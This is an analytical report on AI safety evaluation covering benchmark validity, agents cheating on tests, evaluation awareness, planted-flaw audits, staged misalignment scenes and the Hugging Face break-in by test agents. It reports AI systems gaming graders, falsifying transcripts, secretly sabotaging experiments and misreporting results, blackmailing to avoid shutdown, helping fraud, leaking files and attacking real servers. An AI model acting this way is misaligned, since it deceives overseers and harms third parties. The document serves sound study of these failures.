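The 38 percent matters because a scale needs a reference point. Thermometers are comparable because their scales refer to physical events such as the freezing of water. Most toxicity scores have no such reference point, so a fall in a model's score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that its users meet half as much harm. However, a benchmark can measure well or badly whether it cites a regulation or uses its own definition, so the 38 percent is better evidence of how designers justify their work than of how many benchmarks are valid.

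The 68 percent seems more serious for anyone worried about agents. A model may answer perfectly when asked whether it is acceptable to delete another team's file, then delete the file twenty steps into a job. Testing single exchanges is enough for some risks, though, since one answer containing instructions for a weapon could cause the harm by itself.

Yu and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A benchmark's scenarios stand in for an abstract idea such as safety, and a numerical score stands in for the model's behaviour in those scenarios. In Gray Swan's example, one shared cache represents many situations in which an agent might damage other people's work, and a yes or no represents what the agent did to the cache. Using another AI model to do the scoring adds one more proxy.

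Their ten recommendations aim to make these links stronger. Designers should state which risks a benchmark leaves out, search for failures nobody has predicted, justify their severity scales, record exact model versions and draw test cases from real conversations. They should also keep revising their benchmarks with the communities that AI affects. One recommendation is to adjust failure rates for how often people actually make each kind of request:

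calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark and 84.8 percent of the sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05 percent of requests involved self-harm and 5.93 percent involved sexual content. The formula therefore gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests and 9,000 unrefused sexual requests per million requests of all kinds. Yu and colleagues report a figure equivalent to 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula. The adjustment still ignores severity, and 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 explicit stories.

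Yu and colleagues also built a sample benchmark about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency could use this estimate to decide which company to approach first, but a parent could learn little from it about which chatbot is safer. The benchmark relied on an AI grader, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of 30 sampled items.

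### Safetywashing

In 2024 researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities raised a different objection, that many safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They tested for the problem as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
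2. They put all the tests on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8 percent of the variation and served as a general capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings matched.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation. For m models without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(m(m² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

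Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low and noted that capability tests correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. Among the tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI model grades, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.621. The two tests' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615.

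That last comparison makes the benchmarks look a little more like capability tests than they are. The general score is built from the capability tests, so each test correlates more strongly with the score than with another single test. Since the score captured 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena is well below it.

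When a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, a higher score may not be evidence that a safety method works. Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 80 on such a benchmark, up from 70, and credits a new training method. If larger models usually gain ten points anyway, the method may have contributed nothing. To find out, the company would need to compare its model with an equally capable one trained without the method. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have a low correlation.

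However, a benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure safety. If more capable models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer, even if the improvement didn't come from safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but add that such systems could do more harm if misused. They also say that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that assigned random scores, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

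MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are also weak examples of safety tests, because they measure which answers people or AI graders prefer. Their high correlations are a good reason not to call a model safer just because its answers are more pleasing, but they are weaker evidence about tests for specific dangerous behaviour.

The term has since taken on broader meanings. Roytburg and Miller use it to criticise researchers for treating benchmarks as stand-ins for moral standards. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, cites Ren and colleagues for the general concern that safety scores may not reflect real progress. Neither use requires a benchmark to correlate with capability, so a benchmark could pass the 2024 test and still face the accusation.

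### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating agents

Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 current models, and the seven with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
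| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This is good evidence that the models behave very differently on these tasks. They all faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

Small differences mean much less. Faisal reports a confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which stretches almost from GPT-6.2 Sol's score to the best Gemini 4 model's. Five repeats of one scenario also aren't fully independent trials. If each scenario counted as only one trial, a model with no recorded cheating could still cheat in up to about 12 percent of similar scenarios, according to the 3/n rule.

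The rates also depend on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. A permitted but self-defeating shortcut might therefore count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under AISI's.

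Instructions can make an even bigger difference. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more in response to such instructions. A test that forbids shortcuts could therefore rank the same models differently from one that doesn't mention them.

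Testers can also miss cheating. Kouremetis notes that one earlier audit found it in 0.3 percent of logs from the Cybench cybersecurity benchmark, and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs. In the new study, 37.1 percent of successes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating. The three figures cover different sets of runs, but differences in auditing may account for much of the gap. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can count how often agents take them. The count should be reliable for those opportunities, but agents may find other ways to cheat that it doesn't cover.

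Cheating also interferes with tests of what a model can do. In Kouremetis's study, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found cases of models obtaining solutions and gaming the grader in its own agent benchmarks. A developer that relies on such tests to decide how dangerous a model is could overestimate the danger.

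A ranking of agents that work alone may not apply to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that a 1 percent rate in Gray Swan's test will hold.

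The objection from *Safetywashing* may apply here too, because newer and stronger models tended to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5. But Gray Swan's results on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, suggest that capability isn't the whole explanation. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to these attacks, ahead of models that had cheated less than they did. If both tests measured only general capability, they would rank the models in much the same order.

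Some people also read the ranking as a sign of how models would behave when more is at stake. Cawley (2026) makes that claim in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic research from August gives it some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment, according to Faisal. But Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and an agent that rarely cheats on those could still behave worse in rarer situations. For example, an agent might never misuse a shared cache because it has never had anything important to gain by it.

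Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Publishing the data helps outsiders check for bias, although they can't inspect the private test items. If companies begin to compete on the cheating score, Goodhart's law will apply to it too. A developer could train on similar tasks without seeing Gray Swan's own.

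### When a model recognises a test

All these results rely on models behaving in tests roughly as they do in use. Models may not do so if they can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, since a model can recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it.

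The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly strong. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could tell records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that simple classifiers could make the same distinction from the models' internal activity. But a classifier may only be detecting the format of the prompt, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question, which wouldn't show that the model thinks it is being watched. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites work by Devbunova showing that classifiers trained on benchmark prompts and chat prompts mainly pick up the standard format of benchmarks. This objection is weaker against Needham's result, which concerns the models' own judgements.

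Fan and colleagues found that models that mentioned a test in their written reasoning refused more requests and got higher safety scores. This is only a correlation, and a prompt that looks dangerous might cause both the remark and the refusal. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representations of being in a test, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. This is better evidence that recognising a test causes some of the change in behaviour.

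*Evaluation Faking* (2025) compared models under different conditions, including when they were told about the evaluation and when they were given a memory of recent evaluation-related interactions. The conditions that most increased models' recognition of the test also tended to make them behave more safely. But in an analysis of 20,032 cases, some models recognised a test without forming any intention to behave better, and some formed the intention but did not produce a safer answer.

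A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 percent of a benchmark's prompts as tests, its measured refusal rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%.

If the model mistakes only 5 percent of real harmful requests for tests, it will refuse about 90.5 percent of them and answer about 9.5 percent. That is more than three times the 2.8 percent it answers on the benchmark.

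Models may also learn about tests from their training data. In *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Großmann cites this result as a sign that evaluation awareness can inflate measured safety. The higher score is misleading only if the models do not become equally cautious with real users.

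The finding matters because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can easily include papers about safety testing. Each new generation might therefore score a little better without becoming safer in use. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test cases from real conversations, which would remove some of the obvious signs of a benchmark, but not all. A model trained on enough text about evaluations may treat a harmful request itself as a sign of a test.

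## Controlled experiments: planted flaws, staged scenarios and training trials

When a model passes every test of honesty, researchers have no known correct answer to check the result against. They can get firmer evidence by controlling part of the situation. They can build a flaw into a model and see whether an audit finds it, place models in invented situations and vary the details, or train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results.

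### Planted flaws

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem. Airports can test baggage screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanners, and AI researchers test audits in a similar way. They train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the investigators find it. Since the researchers know what the flaw is, they can use failed searches to judge the quality of the audit. They call the flawed model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

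In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to investigate. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to the experiment. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. In another 2025 experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

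People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. Its 56 targets are versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. Some always flatter the user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions for each flaw. They taught the flaw through either 3,000 sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. All 56 versions showed their intended flaw more strongly than the original Llama did.

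The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then listed ten guesses about its flaw. A run counted as a success if another AI judged any of the ten correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, in which a second AI wrote a wide range of prompts for the model, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models often reported flaws they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

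How the researchers had trained the target affected success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of target to 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success also depended on the type of flaw. The investigator, using only conversation, spotted an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely caught the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

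Finding a clue was often easier than understanding it. In one case, a model faked its solutions to impossible programming problems. A reading of its internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The game is easier than a real audit because the investigator was told that there was a planted flaw to find and had ten guesses. A real audit has no answer key, so somebody would have to check all ten. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark measures how often investigators miss a flaw but not how often they would report one in a model that has none.

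### Planted and natural flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. Flaws planted this way may therefore be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually from long and varied training.

Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had rewarded bare yes-or-no answers, and one model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. On average, the 80 models kept 85.7 percent of the original model's score on MT-Bench, the set of graded conversations. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7 percent for naturalness, on a scale where 100 means a judge can't distinguish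 it from the original model's.

In another set of 19 models, the flaw was easier to read from the internal activity of models that had stayed close to the original. One reading method's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. An experiment on damaged models could therefore make this method look worse than it is. Nineteen models are too few to settle the matter, and a correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the failures. But the two distortions bias results in opposite directions, so simply lowering AuditBench's success rates would not correct them.

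Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that blends the weights of the original and flawed models:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_flawed

Raising q towards 1 strengthens the flaw but makes the model less natural, so the researchers look for a value that keeps the flaw strong enough and the model natural enough. They also planted flaws that a medical model might pick up from its training data, such as tending to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women or to recommend low doses for Asian patients. To check that a model had learned the bias, rather than, for example, diagnosing arthritis in everyone, they compared its answers on cases with and without the relevant detail about the patient.

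Researchers can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, however natural those flaws are, so success at finding 14 of them is weaker evidence about finding a flaw that nobody has imagined.

### Four failures in staged scenes

Researchers can also invent situations in which an ordinary model, with no planted flaw, misbehaves. In a 2025 study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, models from several companies acted as agents in fictional scenes, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up by testing newer models in new scenes. In most scenes, an AI auditor simulated the people and computer systems around the model. They ran each scene 20 times per model, and another AI then read the records and classified what had happened. They tested one failure, mislabelling, separately,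 with 90 shorter trials per model.

| Failure | The scene | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | A research agent objects to an experiment on another AI, and its managers overrule it | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1; ten other models never did |
| Assisting fraud | A founder who is closing a company asks an agent to hide a $35,000 payment to himself | Agents altered records in 20 of 20 runs with DeepSeek V4, 13 with GPT-5.5, 1 with Claude Opus 4.8 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
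| Motivated mislabelling | A model must label another AI's refusal, and reads that the correct label will help train such refusals away | Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1% |
| Coaching a whistleblower | An agent believes its company is publishing a false safety result, but cannot contact outsiders | Claude Opus 4.5 coached an employee to speak out; no rate is available for coaching, but models leaked information themselves in 0 to 3 of 20 runs |

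In the sabotage scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had gone normally. Many other models also intervened without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Intervening openly still overrides the people in charge, but they know there is a disagreement to resolve.

In the fraud scene, GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs and refused in others. Sometimes it went further and used the founder's laptop to warn the investors. Lynch and colleagues count the warnings as failures too, because the agent might be wrong about the founder's guilt and could not take back what it had disclosed. They think the agent should refuse to help any further. A company could hardly give its files to an agent that might send them to outsiders whenever it suspected a crime, though some readers will sympathise with the agent for warning the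 victims.

The mislabelling study is the most tightly controlled of the four. It used 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow its operator's instructions. The models had to judge whether Sonnet had followed those instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues then varied one sentence of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time when told that training would discourage the behaviour in records labelled "non-compliant", but only 3.3 percent of the time when told the same about records labelled "compliant". The records were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

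A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, largely because the model now tended to give no label. Lynch and colleagues regard declining as acceptable. But even with an explicit option to decline, several Claude models gave the wrong label, Sonnet 4.6 up to 26.7 percent of the time. The comparison with other companies' models is less reliable because the records concerned mass surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important, and Lynch and colleagues did not search equally hard for issues that might sway the other models.

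The new study broadened the concern raised by the 2025 one, whose scenes involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The 2026 failures happened in more ordinary work, such as tidying a spreadsheet or labelling data. The blackmailing models had been trying to avoid shutdown, but in the new study some models helped a dishonest user and others seemed to act on moral objections. Claude models had by then improved greatly on the original blackmail test, but good results on it did not rule out the failures found in new scenes.

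### Are the scenes too contrived?

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda call the original blackmail scene "highly contrived". The same complaint applies to some newer scenes, such as one in which an agent has objected to an experiment for ethical reasons, been overruled, and still has the access it needs to interfere. A model might also treat such a dramatic set-up as the opening of a story and continue it as fiction.

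Lynch and colleagues accept much of this. They say that they set out to find failures and adjusted the scenes to particular models, so the rates are not a fair ranking, and that simulations never perfectly reproduce real use. But they argue that the scenes give early warning of specific failures that developers can measure before they trust agents with more authority. How worrying a scene is depends on whether something similar could plausibly happen and whether the model would behave the same way. They point to one real case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

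This is a good reply to the objection that the scenes show nothing. A model that secretly sabotages an experiment in 11 of 20 runs is capable of sabotage and sometimes inclined to it, and a developer might have doubted both before the study. But the rates are not informative about everyday use. Even for repeats of that one scene, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34 to 74 percent, and nobody knows how often such a situation arises in real laboratories.

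The objection applies less to the mislabelling study. AI models already label data for training, and a labelling task doesn't need a dramatic scenario. Leaving out the sentence about consequences reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 27.8 percent, and a company could do the same. Most of the remaining errors that Lynch and colleagues inspected seemed to come from a loose reading of "compliant", and a clearer definition could prevent many of them.

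### Training on the test and away from it

If a staged scenario reveals a failure, developers can try to train the failure away and see whether the improvement extends beyond that scenario. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this with the failures from 2025. Their test averaged results from three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished pre-training before the blackmail study appeared, so their pre-training data could not have included it.

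They began by training Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenes like those in the test, in which the AI always behaved well. They then wrote better responses to similar scenes, in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. Here the AI itself is never tempted and takes no actions.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
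|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenes like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes, with ethical reasons as well | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of scenes with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour worked much better. The advice matched the result of the largest set of scenes with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

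The model trained on advice did best in a separate automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenes like the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. Such training is arguably worse than none, because it removes a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenes, for example, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The low blackmail rate was also partly misleading, since it rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

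The experiment does not show whether training works best when it looks nothing like the test, because Claude had also rewritten every piece of advice to match Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training, so most of the advice's effect on the test came from its quality. Rewriting the test-like scenes in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

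Kutasov and colleagues saw a more modest effect when they trained models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In one comparison, training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased it.

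Kutasov and colleagues think these methods work because the blackmailing models were falling back on what they had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scene when the AI had a name other than Claude. The stories used in these methods may have given the models a better idea of how an AI behaves. This is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They also warn that the methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it, and that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

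### How far does alignment training carry?

Other trials found that training can affect behaviour well beyond its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. However, existing benchmarks could already measure all ten problems.

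Unwanted behaviour can carry over just as unexpectedly. Engels and Nanda studied models trained on another model's answers and found that removing bad examples from the training data often failed to remove the behaviour. For some sets of prompts, blackmail, one such behaviour, disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, but not when those prompts were deleted. Something in the remaining answers still transmitted it, and they could not identify what.

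Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less encouraging overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from a statement of research priorities, not the result of a single experiment, but it comes from the same company that reported the successes in May, seven months earlier.

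The two views conflict less than they seem to. *Teaching Claude Why* found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and it put its better methods through only a limited set of tests. Lynch and colleagues' July results give some idea of how well those methods generalise, because Anthropic has used the methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. In the fraud scene, Opus 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8 altered records in only 1 to 3 of 20 runs, although Opus 4.6 did so in 8. Yet Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave the wrong label in most of the mislabelling trials where the correct label would have trained away a refusal.

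Training a model to care about ethical reasons might even make it more willing to act on its own moral judgement against instructions. None of these experiments tested this. To do so, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical models with and without the ethical training on the labelling task. A framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, such as the one in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), might then help explain the result.

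### Producing alignment and detecting its absence

These experiments show that developers can make particular kinds of misbehaviour much rarer, and that good training can improve behaviour in situations it did not cover, but not that anyone can give a model an aim that holds in every situation. To check whether they had done so, developers would need an audit that reliably detected failure, and AuditBench suggests that present audits are not good enough.

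Suppose a developer thinks a newly trained model is as likely as not to have a hidden flaw. Let d be the chance that an audit finds such a flaw if it exists, and assume generously that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a flaw is

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and the audit never raises false alarms. A clean audit lowers that chance to 39 percent if the auditor uses plain conversation, which succeeds 35.5 percent of the time, and to 30 percent with the best tool, which succeeds 58 percent of the time. A developer who cites a clean audit in a risk report should therefore state how often the same audit finds planted flaws.

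AI auditors may also be biased. Lynch and colleagues asked the AI auditor that ran their staged scenarios to label the behaviour it had just examined, and told it that a "non-compliant" label would lead to training against the model's refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. When they were told that the other label would lead to this training instead, none of the three made a mistake. An auditor from a different company would have avoided the problem here, but it might be biased on other issues.

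Researchers can test training and auditing together by planting a flaw in a model and then trying to remove it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden misbehaviour in models and found that it persisted through safety training. To test the newer methods in the same way, researchers could take many flawed models and some sound ones, train half of each group on advice and documents, and pass them all to investigators who did not know which was which. The results would show whether the training had removed the flaws or only made them harder to find, and how often the investigators mistook a sound model for a flawed one.

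## Incidents in real systems

In all of those experiments, researchers chose the flaw, the scenario or the training. When an AI agent breaks into a company that never agreed to be tested, people may learn about a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

The published incidents are far from a random sample, though. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI and chooses to publish, and those that do may not resemble the rest. The logs may also have gaps, especially if the agents could alter them.

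In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all published accounts of incidents in which AI agents' actions reached real systems. In every case the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents behave in a badly contained test than of how a customer's coding assistant behaves in ordinary use.

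### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

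ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, which unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents. Over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

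Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they set out to learn how the grader worked, hoping that other ExploitGym records on Hugging Face would help. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

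The instructions had made clear that only the specified flaw counted. METR concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the board's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on for the sake of the goal. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then took another agent's go-ahead, posted with a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. This fits Vaid's finding that cheating spreads from agent to agent.

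### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with a copy of the message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

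The investigators could not run the research model that had driven the attack, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that any important removals are marked. Their remit ended on 13 July. It excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded events before 26 June, although OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, confirms that agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May.

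The evidence was imperfect because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, and the transcripts covered only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. METR looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out.

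METR's other main caveat is that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and three people could not read them all in six days. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed data, described nonexistent differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change under an innocent description, and Sol did not clearly identify this as deceptive. The investigators found no outright lies in Sol's analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

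These problems hardly affect the main facts, because the messages survive in a separate record and Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The problems matter more for exact percentages and for statements about motives. An account of why agents joined the attack depends on which passages an AI model selected from an enormous record, and METR worries that the selection may have made the agents look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

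### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported that a search of 141,006 runs had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

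Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its training and testing. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

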